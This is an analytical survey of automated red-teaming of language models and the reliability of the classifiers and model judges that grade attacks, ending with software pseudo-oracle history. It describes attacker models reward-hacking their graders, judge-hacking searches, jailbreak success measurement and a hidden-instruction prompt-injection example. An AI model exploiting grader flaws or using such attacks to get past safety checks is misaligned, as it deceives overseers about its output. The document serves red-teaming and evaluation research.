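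The search used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2-large, a small model, to write the openings of sentences for GPT-3 to complete. The reward grew with the classifiers' confidence that the completion was false. It also included a diversity term, which grew with the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in each batch. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

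They repeated the search with two other sets of classifiers. They trained one set on CREAK, an older dataset of 11,547 statements labelled true or false, none of them written by GPT-3, and the other on the CommonClaim statements with labels from ChatGPT instead of humans. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on held-back false statements and the share of GPT-3's text that it labelled false, in the Explore sample and in the completions the search produced.

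| Source of the labels | Accuracy on false statements | Labelled false before the search | Labelled false after the search | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political claims, often garbled, some of them misinformation |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Toxic text and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and strings resembling computer code |

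All three searches scored well, but the text from the second and third showed no apparent tendency to be false, and much of it made no claim at all. The classifiers in those two searches had scored it as false for some other reason. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in whatever is grading it.

The classifiers' accuracy did not predict which search would be most useful. The classifier that led to the most useful search was the least accurate on false statements. Each accuracy figure measures only how well a classifier predicts labels like those it was trained on, for similar text, and the CREAK classifier was good at sorting CREAK statements. Casper and colleagues argue that accuracy matters less here than whether the classifier gives the search a suitable reward. They may be right, but they could tell which rewards were suitable only by running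 the searches and reading the results.

The labelled sample contained two earlier warnings. The CREAK classifier labelled 61% of the Explore data false, nearly three times the share that people did, so it was badly wrong before the search began. The ChatGPT classifier's share, 17%, was much closer to people's, and its errors show only when the labels are compared one by one. It agreed with people on 54% of the statements, while two labellers assigning the categories at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 39%. Of the statements that people considered false, ChatGPT labelled only about a quarter false and put half under "neither". It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its failure is poor evidence about how well a language model could label the statements today.

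Casper's team attribute the better result partly to using the target model's own outputs and partly to the third label. The CREAK comparison can't separate these effects, because CREAK differs from CommonClaim in the origin of its statements, the number of labels and its size. The ChatGPT comparison is cleaner because it changed only who assigned the labels, keeping the statements and the three categories the same. The search still failed, so outputs from the target and a "neither" category were not enough, and the human judgements seem to have mattered as well. However, the researchers ran each search only twice, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs.

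### How much the contrast proves

Nobody labelled the completions that the three searches produced. The claim that one search found falsehoods and the other two didn't is based mainly on the researchers' reading of samples, and how much of the 74% was really false is unknown.

There are reasons to think it was well below 74%. The CommonClaim classifier labelled 30% of the Explore data false, while people labelled 22% false. Even if the classifier had caught every false statement, more than a quarter of the statements it labelled false would have contradicted the human labels. If it caught only 44% of false statements, as it did on the held-back statements, that share would have been about two-thirds. Searching for high classifier scores is likely to raise it further.

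The printed samples are also hard to assess. One completion says that presidential nominees "typically purchase steroids" and then becomes nonsense. Contractors were instructed to label a sentence "neither" if it wasn't a complete grammatical statement, and by that rule many of the printed completions are neither true nor false. Casper and colleagues describe the text as often disfluent.

The researchers argue that the classifier had generalised to a kind of falsehood it had hardly seen. Its training data contained almost no politics. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans, one mentioned Democrats and one mentioned Barack Obama. Yet the search settled on political claims, some of which were misinformation. This could also mean that the classifier scored political text unreliably because it had seen so little of it. The search may have found this weakness just as it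 found the CREAK classifier's weakness on insults.

The researchers also report that the CommonClaim classifier did not rate the printed samples from the CREAK and ChatGPT searches as false. This confirms that the classifiers disagree, but it can't show which is right. Having people label a few hundred completions from each search, without knowing which search each came from, would have given much better evidence and added little work to the 40,000 labels already collected.

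A smaller trial produced a firmer measurement. It looked for toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. That classifier labelled fewer than 1% of the 20,000 sampled sentences toxic. The researchers trained new classifiers on its labels and ran the search against the new classifiers only. When they graded the results with the original classifier, it labelled an average of 31% of the completions toxic. Because the search never used the original classifier's scores, flaws peculiar to the new classifiers can't account for the whole increase. When the researchers removed the diversity term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic. The trial shows that a definition learned from a sample can carry over to a search, but it doesn't test whether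 people can work out a good definition, since the toxicity classifier supplied one.

Even in the GPT-3 trial, the researchers knew from the start that they were looking for false statements. They used labelling to decide which statements counted as false. They leave the harder case, where a team has no prior idea how its model might fail, for future work.

### The finished classifier as a filter

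Once the Establish step is complete, the red team has a classifier, so one can again object that a filter would be enough. Casper and colleagues list filtering training data and model outputs among the classifier's uses. As with Gopher, a filter that ran the same classifier at the same threshold would block every completion that the search counted as a success. They write that filtering cannot trivially beat their approach. This is true of filters that existed before the test began, but not of a filter that uses the classifier built during the test.

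The objection does not apply to the first two steps. Before them, no classifier for this kind of false statement existed, and the nearest substitute, CREAK, turned out to be misleading. A filter could not have replaced the work of reading GPT-3's output, deciding what should count as a failure and labelling enough examples to train a classifier.

The CommonClaim classifier would arguably make a very poor filter, because it missed 56% of the false statements held out from training and would have blocked 30% of the Explore sample. That weakness justifies the search only until somebody trains a better classifier on the same labels.

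A stronger defence of the third step is that it exposed the bad classifiers. A developer who looked only at the CREAK classifier's 75% accuracy might have used it to filter out misinformation. The search quickly produced pages of abuse that the classifier labelled false. Exposing the problem depended just as much on a person reading those pages, and anyone who did could see that the classifier was responding to something other than truth.

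### Letting a language model write the criteria

Collecting twenty thousand labelled statements for every new kind of failure is a lot of work, so later researchers have mostly had language models write the definition instead. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed such a method at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A model writes a long list of attack goals, each with its own success criterion. For the goal "say you have won a car", the criterion is "mentions winning a car". Another model then answers whether the target's reply meets the criterion, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the attacker's reward. For harmful requests, the prompt that generates the criteria asks for narrow ones, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money" rather than "explains how to commit ...".

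The method suits prompt injection, where no general classifier could identify failures. A reply that mentions winning a car is a failure if the user asked for a weather forecast and a web page contained a hidden instruction to mention it, but the reply is fine if the user asked for a story about a game show. Beutel and colleagues tested their attackers on 1,102 goals held back from training. By the generated criteria, an attacker without the special training succeeded 2% of the time, and the trained versions succeeded 32% to 42% of the time.

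The filter objection largely doesn't apply to criteria like these, for the same reason as with the secret PINs in OpenAI's later training tasks. The red team can recognise success because it chose the goal, but a filter that blocked every mention of winning a car would be useless.

In a second experiment, the attackers tried to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. This time a general classifier was available, OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm. An attacker trained on the Moderation score alone, in the style of the Gopher study, succeeded 96% of the time according to the API, but 0% of the time by the criteria for the specific goals it had been given. It had learned to obtain some kind of harmful text whatever the goal was. A red team that looked only at the 96% figure might have believed it had tested hundreds of different harms.

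Rewarding the attacker for the average of the two scores helped only a little. The simplest version reached 89% by the Moderation API and 15% by the specific criteria, and versions trained to make several varied attempts reached only 3% by the specific criteria. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attackers found it too hard to meet both goals at once and mostly kept pursuing the general score. They also warn that an attacker may succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. They have anecdotal evidence that narrow criteria make this less of a problem, but they consider it unsolved.

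This kind of automation replaces the labelling but skips the exploring. Casper's team considered it essential to read the target's output, whereas here the model writes each criterion before anyone has read it. A failure that nobody thought of therefore gets no criterion.

Several later systems take the same approach. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an evaluator judges replies against a written description of the risk under test, and another component replaces test cases that no longer match the description closely enough. The automated grading in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares replies with model-written lists of the phrases and topics that a successful attempt should contain.

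*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from Nvidia, used a model to write a scoring guide, or rubric, for each goal. By these rubrics, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the same model before training. The paper then tested both on new goals and measured success with the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. These detectors rely on fixed patterns and other simple programs. The trained attacker succeeded 29.35% of the time and the untrained one 20.87%, so the advantage fell from 51 points to less than 9. Because the second test changed both the goals and the measure, the figures can't show how much of the original advantage came from lenient rubrics.

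Both attackers scored zero on some of the new goals because the model that turned the goals into detailed prompts had changed them too much. The attackers were then pursuing different goals from the ones the detectors checked for. In early trials that rewarded an attacker directly with a fixed garak detector for a single goal, the attacks were simpler and reward hacking was more common.

OpenAI still had to add human decisions to its rubrics for GPT-Red. When the attacker seeks content that breaks a policy, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Wallace and colleagues had to reject two kinds of attack regardless of their score. One already contains the forbidden material and only asks for something like a translation, so the user learns nothing new. The other doesn't resemble a conversation that a real user might have. Both exclusions are part of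 the definition of failure, although the rubric doesn't include them.

*GreyZone* (2026) points out that an AI agent's reply can appear to comply without establishing that the action took place, so tests of agents need to distinguish the two. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that generates tests for agents and discards any that lack an observable sign of success or the information needed to check for it. This removes tests with no usable criterion, but it doesn't establish that the criterion is a good one. The CREAK classifier would have met the same requirement. Even for ordinary chatbots, evaluators define a successful attack differently, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that this makes claims about safety harder to compare.

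## The 2026 audit of language-model judges: when the search finds errors in the judge

Automated red teams now use language-model judges for most of their verdicts. People are too slow and expensive to read everything a search produces, and searching for stock refusal phrases reveals little about the rest of a reply. Some earlier safety tests used multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can mark, but people rarely talk to chatbots that way. A judge can grade ordinary text, and developers of judges have usually reported high agreement with human graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on replies collected during attacks and found that the judges did little better than chance.

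### ASTRAL: a language model as the test oracle

Software testers have applied their methods directly to chatbots. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that writes unsafe prompts, sends them to a model and has a second model grade the answers. They call the second model a test oracle and present it as a response to the oracle problem.

The prompts follow a coverage criterion, a rule for which kinds of input a set of tests must include. ASTRAL uses a grid of 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. A language model writes three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, 1,260 in all, so animal abuse gets as many tests as drug offences. Older datasets heavily favoured some categories. The model can also search the web so that the prompts mention recent events. But covering the whole grid does not make the judge's verdicts more reliable.

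To choose an oracle, the researchers labelled 706 replies by hand, half of them unsafe, and had each candidate model grade every reply 20 times. The table gives the averages for four candidates. Llama Guard is a model Meta built to detect unsafe text.

| Oracle | Accuracy | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 90% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 76% | 1.4% |
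| GPT-4 | 86% | 74% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard | 66% | 36% | 2.6% |

(The last two columns come from the paper's raw counts, which show that it prints precision under the heading "recall" and recall under "precision".)

GPT-3.5 beat two newer and more capable models, so Ugarte and colleagues recommend it as the oracle. The newer models raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful replies. The result may be specific to this test, because GPT-3.5 had written all 706 replies. The oracle received each reply without the question, although some replies are harmful only as answers to a particular question.

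The same group later ran the 1,260 prompts on two other models and read every reply that the oracle flagged. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) confirmed 148 of 161 flags for DeepSeek-R1, a precision of 92%, but only 13 of 20 for OpenAI's o3-mini, a precision of 65%. If the replies it passed were harmless, the oracle wrongly flagged a similar share of each model's harmless replies, 1.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0% for o3-mini (leaving out 565 prompts that OpenAI's system blocked). Precision was higher for DeepSeek-R1 because it gave more than ten times as many unsafe replies, so false alarms were a smaller share of its flags. The same oracle's flags therefore become less reliable as a model becomes safer.

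A larger test of o3-mini before its release gave almost the same precision. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) used 10,080 prompts and confirmed that 79 of the 122 replies the oracle flagged were unsafe. They found eight more unsafe replies among those it had marked "unknown". They did not read the 9,929 replies it had marked safe, so the test gives no estimate of how many unsafe replies the oracle missed.

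### What the audit labelled

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used five attack methods against four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A judge called StrongREJECT scored each reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only replies that scored above 0.5. Of the 6,642 labelled replies, the researchers labelled 2,370 and contractors labelled 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

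The labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. Labellers judged whether the model had complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Under a stricter definition of harm that required the instructions to work, more of StrongREJECT's flags would have been false alarms.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%. The counts imply the opposite. Schwinn and colleagues also write that the number of replies falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If so, the top three of the five levels can hold at most 60% of the replies, which rules out a harmful share of 78%. The counts are therefore right and the percentages have changed places. Nearly four-fifths of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. (There are smaller slips too. The paper once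 gives the total as 6,442, and it refers to four attack methods before listing five.)

### Close to a coin flip

The researchers then tested four other judges on the labelled replies: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They balanced the data so that half of the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 replies. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for random guessing.

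Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a difference between the material used to validate a judge and the material it grades in practice. They distinguish three kinds:

- attack shift, because attacks can produce garbled or unusual text;
- model shift, because each model has its own way of writing;
- data shift, because some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

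The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A red team therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one model holds for another.

A different threshold would not have helped much. A judge can be tested without a threshold by measuring how often it scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives a rate of 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, this rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

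Using several judges did not solve the problem either. Schwinn and colleagues measured the agreement within a panel as

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of judges that label a reply harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. If agreement were a sign of correctness, the judges would have been most accurate on the requests where S was highest. In fact they were nearly unanimous on several requests and still mostly wrong.

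The four judges shared some of their errors. The researchers measured how often each judge was right on replies that the other three all got wrong. If the errors had been independent, each judge would have been about as accurate on these replies as it was overall. But three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. In 1986, software engineers also found shared errors in separately written programs.

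### How a long search turns rare errors into successes

Safety tests usually count a request as a successful attack if the judge flags any reply to it. Rare errors therefore add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has probability p of producing an error, the probability of at least one error in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the model under test gives a harmful reply to a particular request once in 100,000 attempts, or 0.001% of the time.

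| Attempts | Chance of at least one false success | Chance of at least one real success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

After 10,000 attempts, the red team is almost certain to have recorded a success, but there is only about a 10% chance that the model has produced anything harmful. On average, the judge flags ten harmless replies and 0.1 harmful ones, so about 1% of its flags are correct. The chance of a false success stays below 5% only if the judge wrongly flags no more than about one in 200,000 harmless replies.

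The same judge might make a good filter. It would block one harmless reply in a thousand, which many operators would accept, and let no harmful replies through. But that error rate can ruin a test that gives the judge 10,000 chances to make a mistake and counts even one mistaken flag as a failure.

Real errors aren't independent, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar replies. The table therefore understates the problem for requests that would produce many false alarms and overstates it for those that would produce none.

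Best-of-N, one of the audited attacks, can make 10,000 attempts at a single request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. The judge's scores don't influence the next attempt, so the attack finds the judge's mistakes by accident. Schwinn and colleagues call this implicit judge hacking.

The 2026 audit calls the other possibility explicit judge hacking. An attack called GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to decide what to try next, so if a harmless reply mistakenly gets a high score, the search moves towards similar replies. The search that used the CREAK classifier in 2023 went wrong in the same way. A very low false-alarm rate on ordinary text gives some protection against accidental exploitation if the search isn't too long. It gives much less protection against a search that learns from the scores, because even a rare mistake can become common once the search has found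 it.

JailJudge's lowest result, the 0.48 on Llama-3.1-8B, was for GCG-REINFORCE, and its highest was for GCG, a related attack that gets no feedback from a judge. This fits the explanation, but it is only one judge on one model. The paper's categories also aren't entirely clear, because it classes the PAIR attack as independent of judge feedback after describing it as using feedback from a safety judge.

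Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed. Schwinn and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks mainly stop a model from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful. They acknowledge that the way they selected responses contributed to the flat ratings. StrongREJECT had probably filtered out most early-stage refusals before anyone labelled them, so an attack that turned refusals into harmful answers could appear to have had no effect.

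Asking the judge again can remove errors that vary by chance, but not errors it makes every time it sees a certain kind of reply. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if a judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the attacks' ranking didn't change. When the researchers turned off the judge's randomness, the rates didn't fall at all, so the whole drop had come from verdicts that varied by chance.

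### Correcting the success rate

Schwinn and colleagues correct an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In an invented example, the judge flags replies to 90% of requests under attack A, but only 20% of those replies are harmful. Under attack B, it flags replies to 50% of requests, and 60% of those replies are harmful. The corrected success rates are 18% for A and 30% for B, so the correction reverses their ranking. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

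The correction may understate Best-of-N's success rate. It applies a precision measured on single replies to a success rate counted by request, and a long search can produce many flagged replies to the same request. If attack A had ten flagged replies for each request counted as a success, and each reply had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful 89% of the time, and the corrected success rate would be 80% instead of 18%. The reversal is most convincing for tests that stop at the first flagged reply.

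Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise red teams to collect several flagged replies for each request. This works well when the judge's precision is moderate and its errors vary. With the 1% precision of the earlier example, even ten flagged replies would include a harmful one less than 10% of the time. If the judge flagged all ten because of the same error, they would be no more useful than one. Having a person read the flagged replies would be more reliable, and there may be few to read because the judge has already discarded the rest.

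Multiplying by precision also does nothing about misses. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate for single attempts as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true share of harmful replies, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. They imagine two systems that each give a harmful reply half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The first system scores 46% and the second 60%. These numbers imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful replies from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The two systems are equally safe and differ only in how the judge misreads them.

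Multiplying by precision would give 38% and 45%, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the missed replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for faulty medical tests. In the same notation it is

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which gives the right answer, 50%, for both systems. People have to label a sample of harmful and harmless replies so that the team can estimate both error rates. In one of the examples that Lee and colleagues give, with a judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, about 200 labelled replies are enough to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points.

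The sample must come from the system whose score is being corrected. If a team corrected the first system's score with the judge's error rates on the second, it would get 27% and conclude that the first system was much safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this kind of shared calibration. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set has TPR − FPR = 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in its estimated false-alarm rate can move the result by almost ten points.

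### The effect of labelling only flagged replies

The audit can't supply the two error rates that this formula needs, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless. Schwinn and colleagues left these replies out because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling millions of refusals would have used up their budget without revealing many errors. But this choice leaves StrongREJECT's misses unmeasured, and it makes the other judges look worse than they would on ordinary replies.

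Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. StrongREJECT flags 90 of the harmful replies and 320 of the harmless ones, and a second judge flags the same 410. The second judge is right about 9,670 replies, an accuracy of 97%. Among the 410 that an auditor would label, it is right about only 90, or 22%. If the auditor balances the sample so that half the replies are harmful, the second judge's accuracy becomes 50%, because it labels all of them harmful. A judge can therefore score near chance in such an audit and still be accurate overall, but the near-chance score means that it cannot correct the first judge's mistakes.

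Other data suggest that this selection had a large effect. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled replies that no judge had selected beforehand. It classified 90% of them correctly, with a precision of 83.5%, and caught 97.4% of the harmful ones. The audit shows the classifier close to its worst, while Gao's results probably show it at its best, because the replies came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate it.

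Gao also tried three small chat models as judges on the same replies. Their errors were mainly misses, which the audit could not have measured. People judged about 45% of the replies harmful, and the chat models caught 65%, 17% and 6% of those. Judging by the reported figures, a red team would have measured a harmful-reply rate of 53% with the HarmBench classifier and 36%, 8% and 3% with the chat models. Gao hadn't tuned the instructions for the chat models, and better instructions might have helped.

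Although the title's coin flip doesn't describe the accuracy of judges in general, the result matters to red teams because they report flagged replies as successes. If most of these replies are false alarms and a second judge can't identify which, the team needs people to read them.

### Easier requests and harder tests for judges

Besides correcting success rates, Schwinn and colleagues offer two new datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges did best and drops the other 59, raising the judges' average accuracy to 70%. The researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, so some of the improvement may be luck. More seriously, a red team using ReliableBench would stop testing for the harms that judges are worst at recognising. The dataset may be reasonable for comparing two attacks, but it would be a poor way to decide whether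 a model is safe to release.

The other dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. Developers can use it to test new judges for known mistakes. A good score would show that a judge avoids these mistakes, but the judge might still make others that the dataset doesn't contain.

### What newer evidence adds

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a later result that is more favourable to panels than the audit was. Models from several families voted on whether each reply complied with a harmful request. Compared with human labels, the panel's precision was 88% and it caught 92% of the harmful replies. This doesn't contradict the audit outright, because a panel can do well on a mix of easy and hard replies even if its members make the same errors on the hard ones.

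More recent judges still disagree with one another. *MultiBreak* (2026) finds that attack success rates measured with Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differ by about 30% for the same attacks on two of the target models. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven judges on Chinese-language replies from four recent models. On replies to disguised requests, no judge had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, and two of the disguises made all seven miss more harmful replies. A group of language models produced the reference labels and experts checked only a sample, so the test may overlook errors that the judges share with those models.

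A strong current model can agree closely with people when its instructions are specific. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded AI agents against written requirements for each task and matched human graders on 96% of 941 decisions. It judged whether an agent had followed a procedure and completed its work, which is usually easier to decide than whether a reply is harmful. The agents were also trying to do the tasks, and nobody had searched thousands of their attempts for the one GPT-5.5 would score most favourably.

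## Twenty-seven versions of one program, 1986: using a second system as the check

Software testers were checking one system against another long before anyone used panels of language-model judges. In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a way to test programs whose correct answers nobody knows. A second programmer writes another program for the same job without looking at the first. The tester runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If they differ, and only one answer can be right, at least one program is wrong, and somebody has to find out which. If they match, the tester moves on to the next input.

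The method works for almost any program, but writing everything twice is a lot of work. Carzaniga, Goffi and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Checking Oracles from Intrinsic Software Redundancy*, reduced that work by using duplication already present in a system. One of Google's Java libraries, for instance, has a method that stores a single value and another that stores a collection, so storing a value should have the same effect as storing a collection that contains only that value. They found 529 such equivalences in several libraries with about 40 hours of work. But two methods often run some of the same code, and then they can return the same wrong result.

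Separately written programs can also agree on a wrong answer if their authors make the same mistake, and a comparison can't detect this. How much it matters depends on how often it happens. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of the inputs. At that rate, agreement would be very strong evidence that an answer is right. Some engineers in the 1980s relied on this reasoning and proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on large numbers of inputs and assuming that matching outputs were correct. Others put the comparison into the finished product. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount.

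### The experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, including the launch decision. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared.

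The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a twenty-eighth program that earlier work had run on several million test cases. They would not have noticed a mistake common to all 28, but it would only have made them undercount the shared failures.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

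P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that two or more programs fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. The recorded failure rates give about 127 such inputs in the million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

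Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake. About half of the 45 faults they found appeared in two or more programs.

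### How well one version would have checked another

The published counts also show how useful these programs would have been as pseudo-oracles. Suppose version 8, which failed 323 times, is the system under test. The table shows what a tester would find by comparing it with each of three programs from the other university.

| Second program | Its own failures | Failures shared with version 8 | Version 8 failures sure to cause a disagreement | Disagreements where version 8 was right |
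|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 323 | 260 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 287 | 9,620 |
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0 | 613 |

Version 20 failed on every input that defeated version 8. Independence predicts 0.3 shared failures for this pair. If the two programs gave the same wrong output each time, the tester would investigate 613 disagreements, find version 8 right in all of them, and conclude that it had no faults. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment and would have been a much better check, because it failed on different inputs. It would also have been a lot more work, with more than thirty false leads for every real failure. (Many of those would come from the same few faults, so the tester wouldn't have to investigate each one separately.)

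Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure whenever both programs got any of the 241 results wrong, even if they got different results wrong. In those cases the two programs would still disagree, and a comparison would catch the failure. The number of shared failures is therefore the most that a comparison could miss.

### The dispute

The experiment annoyed several researchers who had developed and promoted the use of multiple versions, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had used a casual programming process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

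About five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The 200 tests were an entry requirement for the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. UCLA's later specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed much of the design, which leaves less room for variety. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. One of the critics had taken part in a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which did test for independence and also found that failures were not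 independent.

The reply is convincing on these points, but one criticism matters for testing. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that several versions produce a wrong result only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but in testing it helps when two programs fail in different ways, because the disagreement exposes the failures. Knight and Leveson's better answer was that a later analysis had voted on each of the 241 results separately, and the outcome was the same. Each result is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same one must agree. This suggests that comparing those results would have missed most of the shared failures.

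Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently, and that nobody should assume independence when calculating the reliability of a critical system. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to 40. With independent failures, it would have been about one.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

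Coding agents have removed most of the work of writing a program many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

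The other 21 often failed on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Much of the expected figure comes from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Among the Rust programs alone, the researchers expected about 5 shared failures and observed 419.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line. Changing the programming language or the agent didn't reliably help. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote of three programs still reduced the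 average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### Searching for disagreement between neural networks

Davis and Weyuker's method doesn't specify which inputs to try. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searched for inputs on which several neural networks give different outputs. Comparing similar systems this way is called differential testing, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classifies it as a pseudo-oracle approach.

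The search starts with an input that all the networks put in the same class c, such as a photograph that they all label "car". It picks one network, j, and changes the photograph step by step to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c],

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c for input x, the sum runs over all the networks except j, and λ₁ sets the balance between the two terms. This pushes network j away from "car" while holding the others to it. Because the researchers had full access to the networks, they could calculate how each small change to the photograph would affect this quantity. They added a term that rewards activating parts of a network that earlier tests had left inactive, which made the tests more varied.

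The changes also had to leave the correct answer unchanged, for example by only brightening or darkening the whole picture. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but when the picture was slightly darker, it steered right, into the guardrail.

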